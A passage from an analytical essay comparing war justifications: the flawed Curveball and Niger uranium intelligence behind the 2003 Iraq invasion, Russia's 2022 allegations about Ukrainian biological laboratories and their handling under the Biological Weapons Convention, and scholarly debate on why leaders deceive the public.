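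The division chief says he then warned John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and mentioned problems with the reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin does not remember any such warning, and Tenet says he and the division chief did not discuss Curveball. The WMD Commission did not take evidence under oath and left the conflict unresolved. It was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but noted that they had become milder as officials passed them up the hierarchy and wrote them down. It found no sign that anyone had told Powell about them.

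Powell therefore told the Council about an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile plants and was present when an accident killed twelve technicians in 1998. The eyewitness, Curveball, had lost his job in 1995, and travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. Powell also used information from the defector already known to be a fabricator. A defence intelligence official who knew about the fabrication notice attended both final preparatory meetings without realising that the information came from that man. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion.

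### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely, because a French-run consortium controlled the mines. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, but said an Iraqi delegation had come in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. The trip changed few minds. A State Department analyst thought it supported his doubts, while a CIA officer thought the 1999 visit gave some support to the reported deal.

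In the October estimate, the State Department's analysts called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". Few readers are likely to have connected the remark with those claims, because the estimate's editors had moved it while rearranging the text. It ended up in an annex about the aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The State Department's analysts did not notice the move when they checked the draft.

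The doubters briefly prevailed when President George W. Bush's staff removed the claim from his 7 October speech in Cincinnati. Tenet had telephoned the White House to object, and the CIA had sent a fax explaining that the evidence was weak and that one of the two mines in question was flooded. The CIA also told Congress that the British government, which had published a similar claim in September, was exaggerating.

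On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers that purported to record the sale. A State Department analyst was immediately suspicious. The papers bore a "funky" stamp that also appeared on an accompanying document about a military campaign against the major powers. Iraq and Iran were to take part in the campaign, and Niger's embassy in Rome was to direct it. The analyst's bureau offered copies of the papers to the other agencies a week later. The CIA's analysts had not asked for them because they thought they already had the text, and the agency's set ended up in a vault.

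Bush's State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 included the claim again. This time he attributed it to the British, whose version the CIA had criticised to Congress less than four months earlier. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked him to remove it. Powell did not repeat it to the Security Council the following week.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it received them from the United States. They contained misspellings, wrong titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The same impossible date had been in the intelligence reporting that reached the CIA by March 2002. IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council about the forgery on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

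### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. ElBaradei's agency looked for nuclear work, while a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they withdrew in mid-March, and ElBaradei's had carried out 218 at 141 sites by 7 March. Iraq obstructed them much less than it had in the 1990s, though its cooperation was far from complete.

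The inspectors could test specific American claims. IAEA staff examined Iraq's rocket programme and found that the evidence fitted Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. Blix's teams visited the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the American agencies had identified in their estimate as a biological weapons site, and found no weapons work. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix said his teams had found nothing to support the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons plants.

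Blix said that Iraq's cooperation had come late and that questions about its old stocks remained, and he asked for months to answer them. Inspections had exposed false charges against Iraq, but they had also confirmed the American agencies' claim that it was deploying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. By early March Iraq was destroying those missiles under UN supervision, so inspections were dealing with a real violation without a war.

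Blix had asked intelligence agencies for their best information about where to look, and the sites they suggested yielded no banned weapons. In a passage that Moise quotes, he wondered how there could be "100-percent certainty" that the weapons existed and "zero-percent knowledge about their location". He allowed that the agencies might have had other evidence that they could not share, but they had none.

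### How the accusers answered

CIA analysts dismissed the inspectors' results. They suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA about the tubes, and blamed the finding at Amiriyah on Blix's inexperienced staff. On 16 March, nine days after ElBaradei's report, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. He added that Saddam "has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons" (quoted in AlterNet's *We Told You So*, 2005). Even the CIA believed only that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Cheney later said that he had misspoken.

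The case also contained so many charges that disproving one could not defeat it. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the CIA what evidence it had for a nuclear programme apart from the tubes. The agency cited the uranium reports without mentioning that anyone doubted the papers behind them. The previous October, when the CIA wanted the uranium claim removed from the Cincinnati speech, it had told the White House that the purchase hardly mattered because Iraq already had a large stock of uranium. Either the tubes or the uranium reports could support the nuclear charge when the other was set aside, although both were bad evidence. Moise contrasts this with the claim of a second Tonkin attack, which depended on whether a single event had happened.

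He also thinks the administration had stopped caring about the scale of the threat. By March it was obvious that Iraq could not have hidden weapons programmes as large as American officials had described. But it might have hidden programmes a third of that size, and the administration would have considered those reason enough for war. The inspectors could therefore cast doubt on almost everything Powell had said without changing the decision.

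Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, quotes Powell telling the Council that leaving Saddam with such weapons "for a few more months or years is not an option". No inspection could answer this argument, because Powell assumed that the weapons existed, while Blix wanted more months to find out whether they did. Kaufmann finds similar circular reasoning in the administration's wider case, in which officials cited Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

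### Did politicians press the analysts?

The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations. It blamed "group think", a shared assumption so strong that no one used the agencies' own procedures for challenging it. In a March 2005 letter to Bush, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Robb-Silberman panel said the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on the Iraqi weapons. The panel also found that no analyst had changed a judgment under pressure.

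Neither body examined how policymakers had used the intelligence, which was a large part of the question. The senators put off examining whether officials' public statements matched it, and The Independent complained at the time that their report did not address political manipulation at all. Senator Ron Wyden voted for the report's findings but added his own remarks on failures of both policy and intelligence, as his office explained in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004). The Robb-Silberman panel had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the panel's acknowledgment of this limit.

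When the Senate committee returned to the subject in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had repeatedly stated as fact things for which the intelligence was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* reproduces his statement. The committee's findings were more mixed than his summary. The administration's statements about Iraq's nuclear programme had generally matched the agencies' estimates but left out the disagreements. Its claims of a partnership between Saddam and al-Qaeda had gone beyond the intelligence.

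British inquiries reached similar conclusions. Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but found that the government's September 2002 dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence and left out warnings about how limited it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it found that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options.

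The inquiries disagreed more sharply about the uranium. Butler thought Britain's statement that Iraq had *sought* uranium in Africa was well founded, because it drew on intelligence other than the forged papers. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and by June 2003 the CIA no longer thought it had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had done so. The survey group did not set out to judge whether politicians had pressured anyone.

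Kaufmann rejects the American inquiries' main conclusion that the errors came from the intelligence agencies. He argues that senior officials had already decided on regime change and picked the assessments that would help them sell it. He cites the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, who said in May 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the one reason "that everyone could agree on". That suggests the weapons were at least partly a pretext, even for officials who believed Iraq had them.

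The record supports Kaufmann on what officials told the public, but not on where the errors began. CIA analysts misjudged the tubes and defended Curveball against colleagues who were trying to warn the leadership. Much of the evidence that nobody pressured the analysts is their own word, which makes that finding less reassuring. A senior officer who helped oversee the estimate recalled a growing conviction that war was inevitable. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded conclusions that fitted the consensus. In an April 2004 staff survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts complained of managers who made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical branch. Conformity was therefore not limited to work on Iraq, and politicians who wanted a particular answer could benefit from it without giving an order.

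### Why Iraq could not prove that it had nothing

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, to keep inspectors from learning what it had owned. When Iraq's main biological weapons plant was destroyed in 1996, UN staff supervised the work and could confirm it. No inspectors had witnessed the earlier destruction, so Iraq could offer only its own word, which had no credibility after years of deception. The survey group also judged that Saddam wanted to leave some doubt so that Iran would think he might still be dangerous.

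Searches could reduce the doubt but not remove it. Suppose Iraq had run twenty hidden sites and inspectors had an independent one-in-ten chance of detecting each. They would have had about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of missing all twenty. With only two sites, the chance of missing both would have been 81 percent. Months of empty searches are therefore much stronger evidence against a large programme than against a small one. An accusing state willing to attack over a small programme can always say that the inspectors have not looked hard enough.

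The analysts also treated the lack of evidence as a sign of Iraq's guilt. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of "fruitless searches" for the mobile plants "indicate they are well hidden". Intelligence officers tended to assume that Iraqis who denied that weapons existed were lying or ignorant, and to value those who reported weapons. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

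On 7 December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of its weapons programmes, as the Security Council had demanded. The CIA's weapons analysts reviewed the nuclear section and objected that Iraq had not explained its purchases of aluminium tubes or acknowledged its efforts to obtain uranium from Niger. The Niger deal existed only in forged papers, so Iraq could not have met the second objection without making a false confession.

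## What did Russia allege about Ukrainian laboratories, and who could check it?

In March 2022, Russia claimed that Ukrainian laboratories were working on biological weapons for the Pentagon. Russian troops had already been in Ukraine for more than a week, so the claim served mainly to justify a war that had begun. No international body had the standing right or the staff to inspect the laboratories. In Iraq, by contrast, international inspectors tested the American claims, but the invasion went ahead anyway.

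### What the laboratories were

The sites were public health and veterinary laboratories, which diagnose infectious diseases in people and livestock. Ukraine owned and ran them, and some received American support under a programme that dates from the end of the Soviet Union. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how the Soviet collapse left weapons, research sites and newly poor weapons scientists scattered across many new states. In 1991 the United States began paying to secure the nuclear weapons in those states. It later extended the work to biological sites and to scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. In August 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise from spreading.

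Parts of the Russian charge were therefore true. The Pentagon did pay for work in Ukrainian laboratories, and some of them held dangerous pathogens. The dispute was about the purpose of the work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets states keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, and bans types and quantities that no such purpose justifies, so whether a laboratory can legally hold anthrax samples depends on what they are for.

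### When the charge became prominent

By 2022, Russia had been making accusations of this kind for years. Zanders traces the campaign to Georgia, where an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi drew repeated allegations from 2011. One of the earliest articles about Ukraine appeared in October 2013 and attacked a laboratory under construction near Kharkiv. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos recounts that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement in Beijing on 4 February 2022 that complained about "bioweapons activities by the United States and its allies". The statement did not name Ukraine.

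Putin gave other grounds for the invasion in a televised speech on 24 February, its first day, and did not mention laboratories. He complained of NATO's expansion, said Ukraine's leaders wanted nuclear weapons, and said Russia had to protect people in eastern Ukraine from genocide, a claim that Ukraine promptly took to the International Court of Justice. He promised to "demilitarise and denazify" the country and invoked the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

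On 6 March, the Russian Defence Ministry claimed in a tweet that its forces had found traces of a "military-biological programme" during the invasion. A general presented the details on 10 March, and Russia took them to the UN Security Council the next day. On 13 May, its ambassador told the Council that the laboratories had posed a real threat to Russia, and offered this as a justification for the war.

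Some Russian officials may have believed the older stories. But if the government had invaded to remove a biological threat, it would hardly have left that threat out of the speech announcing the invasion. The dates suggest that officials adopted this reason after deciding to invade.

### The warnings before the invasion

The United States and Britain had spent the previous weeks trying to undermine Russian pretexts by announcing them first. In mid-January 2022 American officials said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces in eastern Ukraine. On 22 January the British Foreign Office accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv, and named a former member of Ukraine's parliament as a possible choice. On 3 February the US State Department said that Russia was planning a propaganda video of a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors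 playing mourners.

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, gave the Security Council a longer list on 17 February. He said Russia might stage a bombing on its own soil, invent a mass grave, fake a drone strike on civilians, or carry out a fake or even a real chemical attack. He admitted that some listeners would remember earlier intelligence that had turned out to be wrong, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

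The two governments published their conclusions but kept most of the underlying intelligence secret. When a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman for evidence of the video plot, the spokesman replied that his announcement was the evidence. Believing such claims without seeing the intelligence required a lot of trust after Iraq, and several allied governments doubted that Russia would invade.

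The warnings did not stop the invasion. The video never appeared. Exposure may have made it useless, Russia may have dropped the plan for other reasons, or the intelligence may have been wrong. A successful warning of this kind is hard to distinguish from a mistaken one because the predicted event doesn't happen in either case.

They had a clearer effect on how governments received later claims. According to the United Nations summary of the Council meeting on 11 March, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, reminded members that Blinken had predicted fabricated allegations. The reminder was persuasive because the invasion had confirmed his main warning. But it was weak evidence about the laboratories, since correctly predicting that a government will lie does not show that a particular claim is false.

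### What Russia said it had found

At that meeting the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, made several charges:

- Ukraine had at least 30 laboratories where scientists were using synthetic biology to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous.
- Researchers were studying whether migratory birds could spread bird flu and Newcastle disease, and which bacteria could pass from bats to people.
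- Ukraine had sent blood serum from "Slavic people" to an American army research institute. Nebenzia added that some biological agents can target particular ethnic groups.
- Ukraine had hurriedly destroyed the evidence when the invasion began.

Ukrainian scientists did destroy pathogens. Zanders explains that they were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that shelling or untrained soldiers might release the pathogens. The bird and bat projects also have an ordinary explanation, because wild animals carry several of these diseases and health services need to know how they spread. Nebenzia's description would fit either public health work or a weapons programme, and listeners could not tell from it which was true.

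Russia said many of its documents were classified papers from captured laboratories. Zanders found that many of the documents detailing projects, budgets and contractors had been publicly available online for years, including on the website of the American embassy in Kyiv. American officials had discussed the funding in open congressional hearings, and scientists had published results from the work. A Bulgarian blogger who had written about American laboratories since before the invasion had already reproduced some of the papers.

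Russia kept adding documents, and in its September statement to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) it cited 46 laboratories and more than two thousand pages. The papers showed that the projects existed and who paid for them, which the United States had never hidden. Russia relied on its own interpretation of the papers to claim that the projects involved weapons. Norway's delegate, who had gone through the documents attached to a later Russian complaint, described them as mostly Russian assertions, interpretations and conclusions.

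Russia had its best chance to prove its case when its troops took several of the research sites, as American troops had taken the suspected sites in Iraq. Neither occupier found the weapons it had alleged.

### What the UN could say

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council on 11 March that the UN was "not aware" of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 18 March she repeated this and, according to the UN summary, added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Her deputy told the Council the same on 13 May.

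These statements were weak evidence against Russia's allegations, though many governments took them as a rebuttal. The UN had no inspectors in the laboratories and depended largely on what states told it. Members of the convention are supposed to declare their relevant laboratories and activities each year, and Ukraine did so, but nobody checks the declarations. In 2022 only 99 of the 184 members submitted one. Nebenzia correctly objected that the UN could not verify what Ukraine had declared. The Soviet Union had joined the same convention and then built a vast secret germ weapons programme in breach of it.

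His objection cast doubt on Ukraine's defence without adding anything to Russia's case.

### The consultative meeting

Nakamitsu had pointed out on 11 March that the convention offered two procedures. Under Article V, members consult one another about a problem, if necessary at a formal meeting. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate.

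Russia took three months to begin consultations. On 13 June it sent Washington a diplomatic note with documents attached and asked for a reply within ten days. Zanders found no sign that it had consulted the United States or Ukraine before then. On the tenth day, the Americans replied that the attachments were unreadable or nearly unreadable, and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and, on 29 June, requested a formal consultative meeting.

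Members had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. That meeting ended without a conclusion. The second opened on 26 August 2022 and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Russia focused on an American patent with possible uses in biological warfare, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could carry more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the Pentagon's funding.

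Eighty-nine members attended, along with Syria, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. Lentzos sorted their statements by position.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the convention | Russia alone |
| Supported Russia's right to ask, and thought questions remained | 8, including China, Iran and Syria |
| Rejected the allegations | 42, besides the United States and Ukraine |
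| Supported the convention and its procedures without taking a side | 12 |
| Attended without publicly stating a view | 25 |

Even the governments friendliest to Russia did not endorse its charge, though they defended its right to ask questions. The meeting still ended without a finding, because a finding required consensus among the members, including Russia and the two states it accused. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat had noticed this flaw in 1972, when he wrote that consultation is redundant between friendly states and "inoperative" between states at war.

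Russia does not seem to have expected answers. On the first day of the September session, other delegates found that Russian diplomats were already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. When the United States and Ukraine replied to Russia's questions, the Russian delegation raised new ones. Its head then said that most of Russia's points had gone unanswered.

### The vote on an investigation

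On 24 October Russia became the first state to use Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate the laboratories and report by 30 November. The commission would have included the United States and Russia but not Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft gave no indication of how the investigation would work.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China were in favour, the United States, Britain and France were against, and the ten other members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Mexico's delegate said it was unrealistic to expect a new commission to report within 28 days. Norway objected that Russia, the accuser, had written the terms for investigating its own complaint.

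Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. The speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) support a slightly more cautious reading. Ireland, Albania and several others said the evidence was lacking, but India and the United Arab Emirates gave procedural reasons, and Gabon did not speak. Ghana wanted a convincing initial case before any formal investigation. A few days earlier, it had also called for "independent and impartial investigations" by recognised bodies, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). So some members declined to support this inquiry without ruling out a better one.

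During the negotiations, several members had asked for a precise mandate and structure. Zanders cites an unofficial account in which Russia did not take up the suggestion, which would be surprising if it wanted the laboratories examined. Even a well-designed inquiry would have arrived after Russian forces had controlled some of the sites for months, so investigators could not have known whether anyone had added, removed or altered the evidence.

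### Why nobody had the right to inspect

The convention's drafters borrowed its consultation clause from a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed, but left out the part that allowed members to verify compliance. In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed.

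Twenty-one years later, Russia accused the United States of violating a treaty that had no inspectors to check the claim. Ukraine could answer every question and still not get an independent finding in its favour. Russia could keep making the accusation with little consequence because no authority could reject it.

Even a state with a true warning would have faced the same consensus rule in Geneva, and in New York a permanent member could have vetoed an investigation of itself or a friend. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate the alleged *use* of biological weapons, but not a hidden programme whose weapons have not yet been used. India and Brazil both responded to the November vote by asking for a binding agreement on verification, as China and Russia had done in their February statement.

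Inspectors could have counted samples and looked for equipment that a diagnostic laboratory does not need, but they would not have settled every question, because the purpose of research is harder to establish than the presence of a stockpile. Russia also might not have accepted their findings. In 2018 Georgia let foreign experts visit its laboratory near Tbilisi, and Russia continued to make allegations about it.

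### The dirty bomb

In October 2022, while the laboratory complaint was before the Council, Russia also accused Ukraine of preparing to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. This time there was an inspectorate, the IAEA, which had looked for nuclear work in Iraq. Ukraine, like most countries, has an agreement that allows the agency to check its nuclear material, and it wrote to the agency asking for inspectors.

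The two cases then proceeded at the same time. The day after Russia filed its complaint about the laboratories, the IAEA said it would inspect two of the sites Russia had named, and inspectors were at work by 31 October. On 3 November, the day after the Council's vote, IAEA (2022) announced that they had finished at three sites: a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a uranium processing plant at Zhovti Vody and a machine-building works in Dnipro. They had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. The Jerusalem Post quotes the agency as saying its staff had "unfettered access". The inspectors also took environmental samples, which can reveal past work with nuclear material, for later analysis.

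The IAEA answered the dirty bomb charge in less than two weeks, but after eight months nobody had independently inspected the laboratories. The IAEA's result was also harder to dismiss because, according to TRT World's *No 'undeclared nuclear activities', dirty bomb evidence in Ukraine*, Putin had called for the agency to inspect Ukraine's nuclear sites "as fast as possible".

The inspectors could not prove that no bomb existed, because the radioactive material can come from a hospital or a factory and the device could be assembled almost anywhere. They could test the claim because Russia had named particular places. If Russia had spoken only of a secret workshop, the IAEA would have had no site to inspect.

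The nuclear and biological accusations differed in more than whether an inspection system existed. Ukraine controlled all three nuclear sites and could let the inspectors in, whereas Russia held some of the laboratories. The IAEA could also compare what it found with what Ukraine had declared, which is simpler than determining why a scientist keeps anthrax. Still, the agency already had trained staff, equipment and agreed rules when the nuclear accusation came. For the biological accusation, governments were arguing about how an investigation might work while deciding whether to have one.

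### The claim returns

Russia never withdrew its allegation about the laboratories. A Russian parliamentary commission reported on the subject in April 2023. That August, Russian diplomats told a meeting on the convention that Russia's questions were still open and that it could restart the consultations whenever it had new evidence.

Russia's allegations gained support from Washington in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that she had uncovered American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused earlier officials of lying about the laboratories' existence and warned of risky research on pathogens. She did not allege that Ukraine or the United States was making biological weapons.

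The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) examined the four slides of declassified evidence. None came from a finished intelligence report. One was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margin, and another was a map that the newsletter calls grossly inaccurate. According to the newsletter, the other two came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

A week later, the Russian Defence Ministry cited the release as support for its allegations, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). If the newsletter is right about the slides, Russia was partly confirming its claim with its own material, now bearing an American intelligence logo. The ministry also went further than Gabbard by calling the documents evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention.

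Ukraine's health ministry replied that people should rely on verified facts and the results of the international consultations, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Health Ministry comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs"* (2026). The ministry could cite the 42 governments that had rejected the charge in 2022, but it had no finding by the meeting or inspectors' report to cite. On 20 October 2026, Konstantin Vorontsov, who had led the Russian delegation at that meeting, repeated the accusation. According to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا* (2026), he said Moscow was waiting for an answer from the United States.

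## Were these lies or mistakes, and how far should outsiders believe such claims?

Russia began pressing its laboratory claim only after it had invaded, so the claim cannot have persuaded anyone to start that war. In the two American cases, the false claim preceded the attack by hours in one and months in the other.

| | Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Ukrainian laboratories, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
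| Time from claim to force | About 15 hours from the reported battle to the first bombs | About seven months from the start of the public campaign | Force came first, by ten days |
| Type of evidence | Radar and sonar contacts, a faulty translation of intercepted messages | Aluminium tubes, an unreliable defector, forged papers, Iraq's past conduct | Papers about projects and funding, with Russia's interpretation of them |
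| Who held it | The US Navy and the NSA | American agencies and a few foreign services | Russia, though many of the papers were already public |
| Internal doubts | The patrol's commander within hours, several senior officials within days | The Energy Department, the State Department's intelligence bureau, some CIA officers | None known |
| Outside checks | None before the bombing | Sixteen weeks of international inspections, which did not find the weapons | No inspectorate, a consultative meeting that ended without a finding |

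Moise sees no close resemblance between the two American cases, though leaders relied on untested intelligence in both. Johnson's officials were in a hurry, while Bush's had plenty of time. But when analysts found the evidence unconvincing, many Bush officials seem to have blamed the analysts. According to Kaufmann, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up a Pentagon office that collected unverified reports and passed them directly to senior decision-makers.

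### Did the leaders believe what they said?

Moise thinks Johnson and Bush both believed their claims, although Johnson soon changed his mind. He is more tentative about Bush, because an administration that hid its doubts would look much the same from outside. His best evidence that Bush believed the claims is that American troops went into Iraq expecting to face chemical weapons on a significant scale.

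In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer accuses the Bush administration of four lies. Officials said they knew for certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They claimed foolproof evidence that Saddam Hussein was closely allied with Osama bin Laden, and implied that Saddam was partly responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also said they were still open to a peaceful solution when they had already decided on war.

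This contradicts Moise less than it seems to. Mearsheimer calls a statement a lie if the speaker knows or suspects that it is false, or arranges true facts to lead listeners to a conclusion the speaker knows is false. By that definition, Bush could have believed in the weapons and still lied about how certain he was. Moise also gives some evidence for the fourth charge. He cites Bob Woodward's account that Bush told Powell and Prince Bandar bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia on 13 January 2003 that he had decided on war. The inspectors were still at work, and the invasion was nine weeks away.

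A leader can also be honest about a danger but mislead people about how soon it will arrive. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), an article on the Chilcot inquiry, argues that Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, did worry that Saddam might one day give weapons to terrorists, but internal documents show that neither government expected it soon. Jervis presumes they thought the public would not take a distant danger seriously enough. Exaggerating how soon a danger will arrive is especially useful to a government that wants to claim self-defence. The Cato Institute reports that Jervis argues elsewhere that the Bush administration lied, by any fair definition of the verb.

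Much of the evidence about whether officials were sincere comes from the officials themselves. *Confronting the Iraq War* (Stieb 2023), a review of Melvyn Leffler's history of the invasion, notes that historians' sources often mislead and rationalise. An outsider judging a claim before the war has even less evidence. Knowing that the leader was sincere would not help much either, since Johnson sincerely believed there had been an attack on 4 August, and he was wrong.

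### Why leaders mislead their own citizens

Mearsheimer expected to find many examples of governments lying to one another, but he had to work hard to find any, and his book includes almost all of them. He concludes that leaders seem more inclined to lie to their own people, particularly in democracies that start wars they could have avoided. He offers this as a theory for others to test, and historians can count only the lies that somebody discovered. The theory is also not very reassuring for foreign governments, because claims made for voters at home reach them too. When Powell addressed diplomats at the Security Council, Americans were also listening.

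Another political scientist, John Schuessler, argues that how a president deceives the public depends on the kind of war he expects. McAllister, Caverley and colleagues (2017), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 21*, debate his book on Franklin Roosevelt, Johnson and Bush. In Schuessler's account, a president who expects a costly and contentious war shifts the blame. He conceals that he is considering war, looks for an incident or provokes one, and then says the enemy forced him to fight. A president who expects an easy war can be more open about wanting it, but he has to oversell the threat to make the war seem necessary.

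Roosevelt is the main example of blame-shifting. In September 1941 a German submarine fired on the American destroyer Greer. The Navy told Roosevelt that the Germans might not have known the ship's nationality, but he told the public that the attack was an unmistakable act of aggression. Schuessler thinks Johnson used a series of incidents in Vietnam to pursue the same strategy more slowly, and classes Bush as an overseller.

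The reviewers doubt that the two strategies are so distinct. Jonathan Caverley points out that Bush also shifted blame, by presenting a preventive war as self-defence. He suspects that presidents deceive the public before almost every war, and doubts that autocrats are any different. Schuessler concedes that both strategies appear in all three of his cases, but still thinks the distinction is useful because Roosevelt hid his intention to fight and Bush largely did not.

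If Caverley is right, outsiders should give little weight to evidence of exaggeration when they judge a threat. Exaggeration shows that a government wants support, which it would also want if the threat were real. Roosevelt misdescribed the Greer incident, but Nazi Germany was as dangerous as he said. Mearsheimer thinks the lie was justified, and Jervis doubts "the comforting thought that only bad policies require unacceptable behaviors".

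### Why open debate did not correct the claims about Iraq

Democracies are supposed to be good at rejecting bad arguments for war, because the government has to defend its case against critics in public. Kaufmann gives five reasons why this failed over Iraq.

Until 2002 the debate was about whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that if Iraq obtained weapons of mass destruction they would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration". In 2002 the administration shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans directly. Kaufmann compares this to a tactic from voting theory, in which the side losing on one issue raises a second that splits the majority. Many people who had favoured containment supported war once the issue was the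 defence of American cities.

The White House also chose which intelligence to make public. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002, it released part of the estimate on Iraqi weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. Officials cited Hussein Kamil, the defector who had run the weapons programmes, as proof that Iraq had lied to inspectors. They did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War.

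Kaufmann's third reason is the president's authority on national security. He cites a poll from December 2002 in which 52 percent of Americans put more trust in the administration and 36 percent in the inspectors. The fourth is the weakness of the press, independent experts and the opposition. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the nuclear claim. The fifth is the fear that followed 11 September. The other four reasons are built into the American political system, so Kaufmann warns against being confident that such failures will not happen again, though he does not predict them from a single case.

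David Greenberg, a historian who took part in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, objects that there was a lively debate, which in his view the wrong side won. Commentators argued against the war in every medium, reporters quoted sceptical experts, and prominent senators opposed it. Both accounts can be true, because the critics got a hearing but the documents that would have helped them most were classified when Congress voted. Corrections made little difference afterwards. Kaufmann cites a poll from early 2004, a year into the war, in which 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed the weapons.

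### Pressure or bad inference?

Jervis at first thought that political pressure explained the CIA's errors, but changed his mind while writing a book about them. In a July 2010 exchange with the writer Thomas Powers in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that analysts had reached most of their conclusions before the pressure mounted, and that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had reached similar ones. The White House also badly wanted a link between Saddam and terrorism, but the CIA refused to endorse one, despite so much pressure that its deputy director for intelligence threatened to resign. Since the agency had held out on that subject, Jervis saw no reason to suppose that it had given way on weapons.

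Powers replied that the errors were too large and too convenient to be honest mistakes. He denied that foreign services had agreed with the Americans, and noted that Germany had made a special effort to warn the CIA about Curveball. He also thought it naive to look for evidence of pressure, because the agency works for the president and rarely resists him for long.

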